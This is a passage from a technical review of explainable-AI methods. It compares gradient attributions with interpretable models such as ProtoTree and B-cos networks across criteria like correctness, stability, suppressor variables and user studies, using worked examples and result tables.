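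Interpretable models strengthen controllability because the explanation is the model itself. Deleting $-2x_2$ from the formula changes the model, which deleting −2 from a list of attributions would not do. Nauta and Seifert see similar promise in letting users disable an unwanted prototype. Interpretable models do not automatically meet the confidence requirement, however. If ProtoTree finds none of its prototypes in a picture, it still follows a path to the leftmost leaf and returns the class stored there. PIP-Net, however, was designed to return scores near zero for unfamiliar images.

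### Linearity and the baseline

No Co-12 property covers explanations of models that combine other models. Linearity adds this requirement for attributions. If a second model $g = x_1 + 4x_2$ has attributions of $(2, 4)$ at the same input, the average of $f$ and $g$ must have attributions of $(4, 1)$.

The linearity requirement transfers badly to interpretable models because it would conflict with compactness. The average of two linear models is linear, but if each uses five features and they share none, the average uses ten. Averaging two decision trees with ten leaves each can require a tree with a hundred leaves. Both original trees might be easy to read while their average is far too large.

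The baseline is closer to contrastivity, since both compare what happened with an alternative. But the alternative in contrastivity is usually another class, while a baseline is another input. As with the lender's model, changing the baseline would change the attributions but not the coefficients. People can read an interpretable model without a baseline, but they need one to work out how much a feature contributed.

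### What ProtoScore adds for prototypes

*From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) turns part of the Co-12 list into an automatic benchmark called ProtoScore. It is designed for models whose prototypes are whole examples, such as a typical heartbeat, instead of parts. In these models, an encoder converts each input into a short list of numbers, which is its position in a space called the latent space. The model classifies inputs by their distance from the prototypes in that space, and a decoder turns the prototypes back into heartbeats that people can look at.

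The benchmark leaves out five Co-12 properties. Monke and colleagues consider completeness, in the sense of coverage, satisfied by design. They omit composition because every method they compare can display its prototypes in the same way, controllability because current prototype models are static, and context and coherence because these need user studies. Nauta and Seifert also call current models static, but they regard direct control over the reasoning as a major benefit worth developing.

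Monke and colleagues define these measures for the seven remaining properties and two new ones. "Closeness" stands for $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is an average distance.

| Criterion | Measure |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of inputs that receive the same class as their prototype |
| Consistency | Closeness of matching prototypes from different training runs |
| Continuity | Closeness of an input's nearest prototype before and after added noise |
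| Contrastivity | Average distance between prototypes |
| Covariate complexity | How clearly each prototype belongs to its own cluster |
| Compactness | $e^{-0.08(M-1)}$ for $M$ prototypes |
| Confidence | Closeness of inputs to their nearest prototype |
| Input Completeness (new) | Share of clusters with a representative prototype |
| Cohesion of Latent Space (new) | How well separated the clusters are |

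Input Completeness tests whether the prototypes represent the training data. The benchmark divides the data in each class into clusters. A prototype represents a cluster if it lies closer to the cluster's centre than the cluster's members do on average. In one model, four of six clusters had such a prototype, which gives a score of 0.67.

Cohesion of Latent Space uses the silhouette score,

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

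where $a$ is a point's average distance to its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other one. If $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, the score is 0.75. The benchmark calculates it for the centre of each cluster and takes the average.

Monke and colleagues compared two methods, MAP and MSP, on a dataset of heartbeat recordings, with five models for each. MAP scored higher in total, at 0.65 to 0.68 against 0.56 to 0.64 for MSP. This lead comes entirely from the new criteria, since both methods average 0.67 on the seven Co-12 properties alone. The main difference is in Input Completeness, where four of the five MSP models scored 0. Three of those four had perfect correctness, so a prototype can receive the same class as every input assigned to it and still be atypical of the data.

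Whether that is a fault depends on what the prototypes are for. ProtoScore excludes methods that deliberately choose prototypes near the boundary between classes, but a doctor trying to understand a doubtful diagnosis might learn more from a borderline heartbeat than from a typical one. Cohesion also describes how the model arranges its data, not what a user sees. Nauta and colleagues left measures of the model itself out of their review, but these are hard to separate from measures of the explanation when the model is the explanation.

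Some of ProtoScore's measures do not fully capture the properties they are named after. It measures correctness by fidelity, although Nauta and colleagues warn that matching outputs do not show that the reasoning matches. Its distances also depend on the arbitrary scale of the latent space. If a developer halves all coordinates in that space and adjusts the later layers to compensate, the predictions stay the same, but a closeness of 0.61 becomes 0.78 under the published formulas. The benchmark's scores therefore violate implementation invariance in the strict sense.

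### What the attribution axioms leave out

The axioms refer only to a function, an input and a baseline, so they don't limit an explanation's size. Integrated Gradients can return 10,000 numbers for an image of 10,000 pixels and satisfy all six axioms. Shortening the list can violate them. If an analyst keeps only the larger attribution in the linear example and reports $(6, 0)$, the total is 6 instead of 4. It is better to show the largest attributions and combine the others into one remainder, which preserves the total.

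The axioms also leave out the reader's needs. An applicant and an auditor who ask about the same score with the same baseline must receive the same attributions, although only one of them may know what the features mean. An analyst can adapt the explanation by choosing the baseline, features and output, but the axioms do not guide that choice. Barbiero and colleagues' August 2025 definition does refer to a particular user, but no definition can show whether real users benefit. In a small study that Nauta and Seifert cite, 15 participants found only 20% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 27% of ProtoPNet's totally useful for identifying a class.

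A better reason to leave out prior beliefs is that changing an attribution to suit the reader would misdescribe the model. For example, a reader who expects $x_2$ to raise the score will find an attribution of −2 implausible, even though it describes the model correctly. Prior knowledge can still guide how an analyst words and presents the result.

The table compares the lists item by item. The last column applies each requirement to the linear model at $(2, 1)$.

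| Requirement | Gradient-based attributions | Interpretable models | Linear example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Axioms rule out some errors; experiments test for others | By design for the reasoning, but not for pictures of prototypes | Both explanations are correct |
| Output-completeness | Completeness, a sum, takes its place | By design if the reader sees the whole explanation | Attributions cover 4 of the output of 5; the formula covers all of it |
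| Reasoning-completeness | Not required | Full for a formula, partial for part-prototype models | Only the formula has it |
| Consistency | Same function, same attributions | Usually compared across training runs; for prototypes, also the same body part across images | Both pass once terms are collected |
| Continuity | No axiom; separate stability tests | Tested with noise or altered images | Coefficients are constant; attributions change smoothly |
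| Contrastivity | No axiom; analysts can explain a difference between scores | By design for part-prototype models | The formula answers any "what if?" question |
| Covariate complexity | No axiom; a feature can be a single pixel | Central: features should be recognisable concepts or parts | Depends on what $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for |
| Compactness | No axiom; dropping features can break completeness | Limits on size or number of prototypes | Two attributions, or three numbers in the formula |
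| Composition | No axiom | User studies; omitted from ProtoScore | A list or a formula |
| Confidence | No axiom | Varies by model | Neither provides it |
| Context | Only through the analyst's choices | User studies; part of some definitions | Depends on the reader's question |
| Coherence | Left out, which protects correctness | User studies or labelled parts | −2 may surprise a reader |
| Controllability | Editing the attributions leaves the model unchanged | Editing the explanation changes the model | Deleting $-2x_2$ raises the output to 7 |
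| Linearity (added) | Required | Not required; can conflict with compactness | Attributions of averaged models are averages |
| Declared baseline (added) | Required | Needed only to measure contributions | Needed for the 6, not for the 3 |
| Input Completeness and Cohesion of Latent Space (added) | Not applicable | Required by ProtoScore for whole-example prototypes | Not applicable |

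## Can a gradient map and an interpretable model be held to one standard?

Comparing the two families item by item assumes that post hoc explanations are worth having. Rudin argues that they are not, at least for high-stakes decisions. Barbiero and colleagues argue that attributions over raw inputs fail a basic condition for interpretability. If these objections hold in general, a gradient map would not be an acceptable substitute for an interpretable model, whatever tests it passed.

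### The case against separate explanations

Rudin's main argument is that if a separate explanation always agreed with the model, people could use it in place of the model, and if it sometimes disagrees, it is wrong in those cases. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know when.

Even full agreement would not be enough, because a stand-in can produce the same outputs as a model from different features. Suppose a model predicts arrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. A stand-in that uses race might match most of the predictions, and its explanation could attribute a prediction of arrest to the person being Black, although the model never uses race. Rudin thinks ProPublica, a news organisation, may have made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race and then accused COMPAS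 itself of depending on race.

These arguments are strongest against stand-in models. A gradient gives the exact slope of the model at one input, rather than reproducing the whole model. It also avoids the error about race, because sensitivity (b) requires zero attribution for any feature the model does not use. An explanation can therefore be true without replacing the model, as long as it is presented as covering only part of the model's behaviour.

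Rudin also objects that partial explanations can leave out too much. In her example, a network's saliency map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute" on the same photograph. The maps show which part of the image the network relies on, but not how it uses that part. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem. A map of the difference between the two class scores would remove whatever the maps share, but it would still show only locations.

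Some of Rudin's objections concern the model more than the explanation. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one, compared with about 5% of forms with five entries. Explaining the output cannot correct these errors. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. An explanation could help with this problem if it listed every input.

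Barbiero and colleagues base their objection on information invariance, the requirement that a model reduce its input to a much smaller summary containing everything relevant. An attribution method assigns a number to every raw input feature but does not guarantee that such a summary exists. Someone who wants to verify that they can predict the model would therefore still have to check more inputs than is possible.

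That is a serious problem for photographs, but not for a lender's model with two inputs, where there is little to summarise. Barbiero and colleagues also reject decision trees and additive models that work on single pixels, so whether an explanation is post hoc does not determine whether it is good. An analyst could also differentiate a concept bottleneck model's output with respect to its concepts, which would give a gradient-based attribution over a short list of human terms.

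### Where an explanation comes from

Sokol and Vogt offer a reply to the general case against post hoc methods. They care more about where an explanation comes from than when it is produced. They call an explanation endogenous if it comes directly from the model and uses the model's own features, and exogenous if it relies on a second model or a different representation of the data. Endogenous explanations are guaranteed to be true of the model.

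One of their examples of a truthful post hoc explanation is a curve of the model's output as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. For the fertiliser model, this curve would show the yield rising until the dose reaches 0.8 and then falling, a pattern that the attribution of +1 does not show.

Gradients and Integrated Gradients are endogenous by this definition because both use the model's own derivatives. LIME is exogenous because it fits a separate linear model, so Rudin's dilemma applies to it. But a true explanation can still mislead, as the attribution of +1 misleads the farmer, so we still need to test what people learn from an explanation even when we know its source.

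A fair comparison of gradient maps and interpretable models needs tasks with right and wrong answers, because asking people whether they find a model explainable is not a good enough test. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) describes user studies by Herm and colleagues in which people perceived a neural network with SHAP explanations as explainable, even in high-stakes scenarios. It also cites research in two areas of public policy where interpretable models were not necessarily more explainable than black boxes. But it warns that the mere presence of an explanation can convince people, whether or not the explanation is true.

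### One test for heat maps and prototypes

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used such tasks to test four kinds of explanation. Grad-CAM was the only gradient-based method. The other three explanations came from ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet, which are models designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence for each class from small regions of an image. The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

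In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and picked the correct one. The main experiments used photographs of 200 bird species. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

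| Explanation | Distinction, model right | Distinction, model wrong | Believed a right prediction | Believed a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 26.4% | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | not tested | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | not tested | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Grad-CAM did best in the distinction task when the model was right. But in the agreement task, participants shown Grad-CAM explanations believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones, with a gap of only 5 percentage points, compared with 20 for ProtoPNet. Neither family did better on both tasks, and participants believed most wrong predictions whichever explanation they saw.

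When a model is wrong, a faithful explanation shows the incorrect class that the model favours, so a low distinction score in these cases does not mean that the explanation is unfaithful. Kim and colleagues therefore also asked participants to pick the class that the model had predicted. With Grad-CAM, participants were correct 69.2% of the time when the model was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. With BagNet, the figures were 50.4% and 30.0%. BagNet predicts the class with the strongest heat map, so participants only had to find the map with the most red and the least blue, but they often failed.

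Nauta and Seifert report scores from Kim and colleagues' study for how well people predict ProtoTree's output. These scores are doubtful, because Kim and colleagues describe the prediction task only for Grad-CAM and BagNet. Nauta and Seifert's figures for Grad-CAM also match its results on everyday photographs, not birds. The study therefore does not show how well people can predict the output of a part-prototype model.

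It does show that people's judgments of similarity differ from these models' scores. The correlation between participants' ratings and ProtoTree's similarity scores was 0.06. Participants understood decision trees, since they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple one correctly. But they could not match patches of the image to prototypes the way the model did.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues' tasks did not test prototype models fairly. The tasks hid the similarity scores and split the prototypes by class, although many such models do not work that way. They also asked for fine-grained ratings, which tend to be unreliable. But ProtoTree's complete reasoning, a path of up to ten decisions, would have been too much for the participants, since it overwhelmed people in the pilot studies.

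### One ranking for many training runs

Another standard that both families could face is consistency across retraining. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove a limit on it. They write $\varphi_j(f)$ for the overall importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as its average absolute SHAP value, and define three properties of a ranking:

- it is faithful to $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$;
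- it is stable if it is the same for every trained model;
- it is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other.

The theorem concerns collinear features, meaning features that are correlated with each other. It assumes that for two such features there are models $f$ and $f'$ that disagree about their order:

$$\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f) \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f').$$

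A complete ranking must put one of the two features higher, say $j$. If the ranking is stable, $j$ is also higher for $f'$. But $k$ is more important in $f'$, so a faithful ranking must put $k$ higher there, which means a complete ranking cannot be both stable and faithful.

The proof is short because it only has to show that one ranking cannot match two models that rank the features differently. It is harder to establish whether training produces such models. Caraker and colleagues argue that it must, but they assume the features are interchangeable, and correlation alone does not make them so. For example, if the target is exactly $10x_1 + x_2$ and the features have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, every accurate linear model will rank $x_1$ first.

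The theorem also applies to interpretable models. Lasso, a common way to train a sparse linear model, penalises the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. According to Caraker and colleagues, Lasso keeps one feature from each correlated group and drops the rest, so the ratio of the kept feature's importance to a dropped feature's is infinite for any positive correlation.

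This is too strong. Take two features with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, whose covariances with the target are $c_1 \ge c_2$, both above the penalty $\lambda$. If Lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute weights, it drops $x_2$ only if

$$c_2 - \lambda \le \rho\,(c_1 - \lambda).$$

With $c_1 = 1$, $c_2 = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, Lasso keeps both features at a correlation of 0.5, with weights of about 0.67 and 0.47, but drops $x_2$ at a correlation of 0.95. If the two covariances were swapped in a new sample, it would drop $x_1$ instead. So when features are strongly correlated, Lasso may select a different feature with each new sample, even though anyone can read the resulting model in full.

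Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They consider this a lower bound because they estimate that their survey had only a 32% chance of detecting instability at a threshold of 10%. In their example of a lending model, income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated. SHAP might rank income as the main factor in about half of 20 training runs, so the reason a bank gives a rejected applicant could depend on the random seed.

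To reduce reversals, they propose averaging the importances over at least 25 models and declaring a tie when two features are too close to separate. They report that this brings reversals below 1%. A scientist who wants to know what the data support may prefer this average, but the rejected applicant needs to know how the bank's model produced the decision, and the average may not describe that model.

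### Must an important feature be related to the target?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, propose a requirement that appears in neither family's list. According to their statistical association property, a method may mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target, meaning the quantity that the model is trained to predict:

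$$x_j \text{ is marked as important} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_j \not\perp y.$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simple example that violates it. One sensor records a signal $z$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, mixed with noise $\eta$. Another sensor records only the noise:

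$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad y = z.$$

A model that uses only $x_2$ can do no better than guessing. But the linear model with weights $(1, -1)$ subtracts the noise and is always right, because $x_1 - x_2 = z$. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable, meaning that it improves predictions although it is unrelated to the target.

Suppose $z = 1$ and $\eta = 3$, so the input is $(4, 3)$ and the output is 1. The gradient is $(1, -1)$, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives $(4, -3)$. Both violate the property because they give importance to $x_2$. Reading the interpretable model's weights as measures of importance violates it too. Haufe and colleagues extend the criticism to additive models, decision trees and sparse models, the last of which may well keep a suppressor.

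A suppressor can even have a larger weight than the informative feature. Wilming and colleagues consider a more general case in which the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best weights are proportional to $(1, -c s_1/s_2)$. With $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, the suppressor's weight is about 1% larger in magnitude than the informative feature's.

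Common faithfulness tests give higher scores to methods that highlight the suppressor. In the sensor example, setting $x_2$ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 4, so a deletion test counts a large attribution for $x_2$ as correct. That attribution is correct about the model, but the association property concerns the world, and it contradicts sensitivity (a). Only $x_2$ differs between the input $(4, 3)$ and the baseline $(4, 0)$, and the output changes, so sensitivity (a) requires a non-zero attribution for $x_2$, while the association property requires zero.

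No method that uses only the function, the input and the baseline could meet the new requirement in general. The function $x_1 - x_2$ might also come from data in which the two features are independent and the target is their difference, so that $x_2$ is associated with the target. The formula and the attributions are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the data.

The distinction matters when people draw conclusions about the world. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so an accurate model subtracts the part that age explains. A doctor who sees the resulting negative weight for age might conclude that getting older protects against the disease. Similarly, a hiring model may give weight to an applicant's sex either as evidence or to remove the effect of sex from another feature.

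*Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about watermarks in images. A model may use a watermark as a shortcut to the answer or merely subtract its effect, and attributions alone cannot show which. If the watermark disappears, a model that used it as a shortcut fails, but one that used it as a suppressor may still work. In the sensor example, $x_2$ is 0 when there is no noise, and the model still returns $z$.

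Haufe and colleagues consider association with the target necessary for debugging, scientific discovery and finding useful interventions. This is too broad, because an engineer who asks whether a faulty second sensor would change the output needs to know that it would, even if that sensor is not associated with the target. The requirement also fails when features are informative only in combination, a possibility that *cc-Shapley* (2026) raises. If the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads, neither coin alone is associated with it, but together they determine it. A method that required association would give both coins zero importance.

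One remedy, called Pattern, replaces each weight in a linear model with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the sensor example, the output is $z$, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$ and the suppressor $x_2$ gets a score of zero. Newer versions extend Pattern to additive models and to explanations of single predictions. Pattern would be a poor guide to the model itself, because changing $x_2$ alone does change the output.

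### Networks without biases

Some researchers change the model so that its explanation satisfies more requirements. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, remove every bias from a network built from sums, ReLUs and common ways of pooling neighbouring values. Multiplying the input by a positive number then multiplies the output by the same number:

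$$f(ax) = a\,f(x) \quad \text{for all } a > 0.$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$, using the chain rule on the left, gives

$$a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(ax) = a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(ax) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The gradient is therefore the same all along the line from zero to the input, so its average along that line equals its value at the input:

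$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x)\,d\alpha = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Without biases, one gradient calculation is therefore enough to satisfy all six axioms, instead of the 128 or so that Hesse and colleagues needed for an accurate integral. When they compared the two methods on three networks for photographs, the results differed by 79% to 98% on average in the ordinary versions, but by at most 1.2% in the versions without biases, where the difference comes from approximating the integral.

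The loss of accuracy was small, but the restriction is severe for some tasks. A bias-free model with income as its only feature must return a fixed multiple of any positive income, so its score cannot level off. A developer could get around this by adding a feature $x_0$ that always equals 1:

$$f(x_0, x_1) = x_0 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1).$$

This model levels off once income $x_1$ reaches 1. At an income of 2, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline attributes the whole output to the constant and nothing to income. All six axioms hold, but the attribution helps the applicant no more than the plain gradient would.

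Removing biases makes attributions easier to compute but does not make the network easier to read. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, tried to improve both. They replace the weighted sum in each unit with

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}^\top x \cdot |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1},$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and $\cos(x, \hat{w})$ is the cosine of the angle between input and weights. With $B = 1$, the unit is linear. A larger $B$ weakens the response to inputs that point in a different direction from the weights. For an input of length 5 at an angle of 60 degrees, the output is 2.5 with $B = 1$ and 1.25 with $B = 2$. The unit reaches its maximum of 5 only if the weights point in the same direction as the input, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect.

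For a given input, the cosine is a fixed number, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Multiplying these matrices together summarises the whole network as $f(x) = W(x)\,x$. A row of $W(x)$, drawn as an image, often resembles the object. Multiplying each entry in the row by the corresponding input value gives contributions that add up exactly to the score.

These contributions differ from gradient times input because $W(x)$ treats the cosine as fixed, although it changes with the input. For example, a unit with $B = 2$, weights $(1, 0)$ and input $(3, 4)$ has a cosine of 0.6 and an output of 1.8.

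| Method | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos summary | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Gradient times input | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.8 |

Raising $x_2$ from 4 to 5 turns the input further from the weights and lowers the output to 1.54, yet the summary shows no contribution from $x_2$. Self-explaining networks have the same weakness when their stated coefficients do not match the gradient. A B-cos unit also satisfies $f(ax) = a\,f(x)$, so gradient times input equals Integrated Gradients here as well. A developer who wants all six axioms should therefore use the gradient, although the summary may make a clearer picture.

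The next table shows how much both changes reduce accuracy on ImageNet. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five with the highest scores, and top-1 accuracy requires the right class to have the highest score.

| Change | Network | Ordinary | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biases removed (top-5) | AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| | VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| | ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% |
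| B-cos units (top-1) | VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| | ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| | DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| | InceptionNet | 77.3% | 75.4% |

Longer training closed the gap for DenseNet-121. B-cos units also made training and prediction up to 60% slower. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended the design to image transformers, and its best models exceeded 80% top-1 accuracy.

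Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues would have accepted a larger loss of accuracy. On average, they would choose a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one. But they had just used explanations that often failed to help them, so their answers are a better measure of how much people like explanations than of how much they benefit from them.

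For B-cos networks, that gain is still unclear. Böhle and colleagues tested the summaries on grids of nine photographs from different classes and measured how much of the positive contribution for each class fell on the photograph of that class. The summaries came close to a perfect score and beat every post hoc method in the comparison. This shows that they can locate the evidence for a class, but not that a person could predict the network's output. A B-cos network also still starts from individual pixels and has far too many weights to work through by hand.
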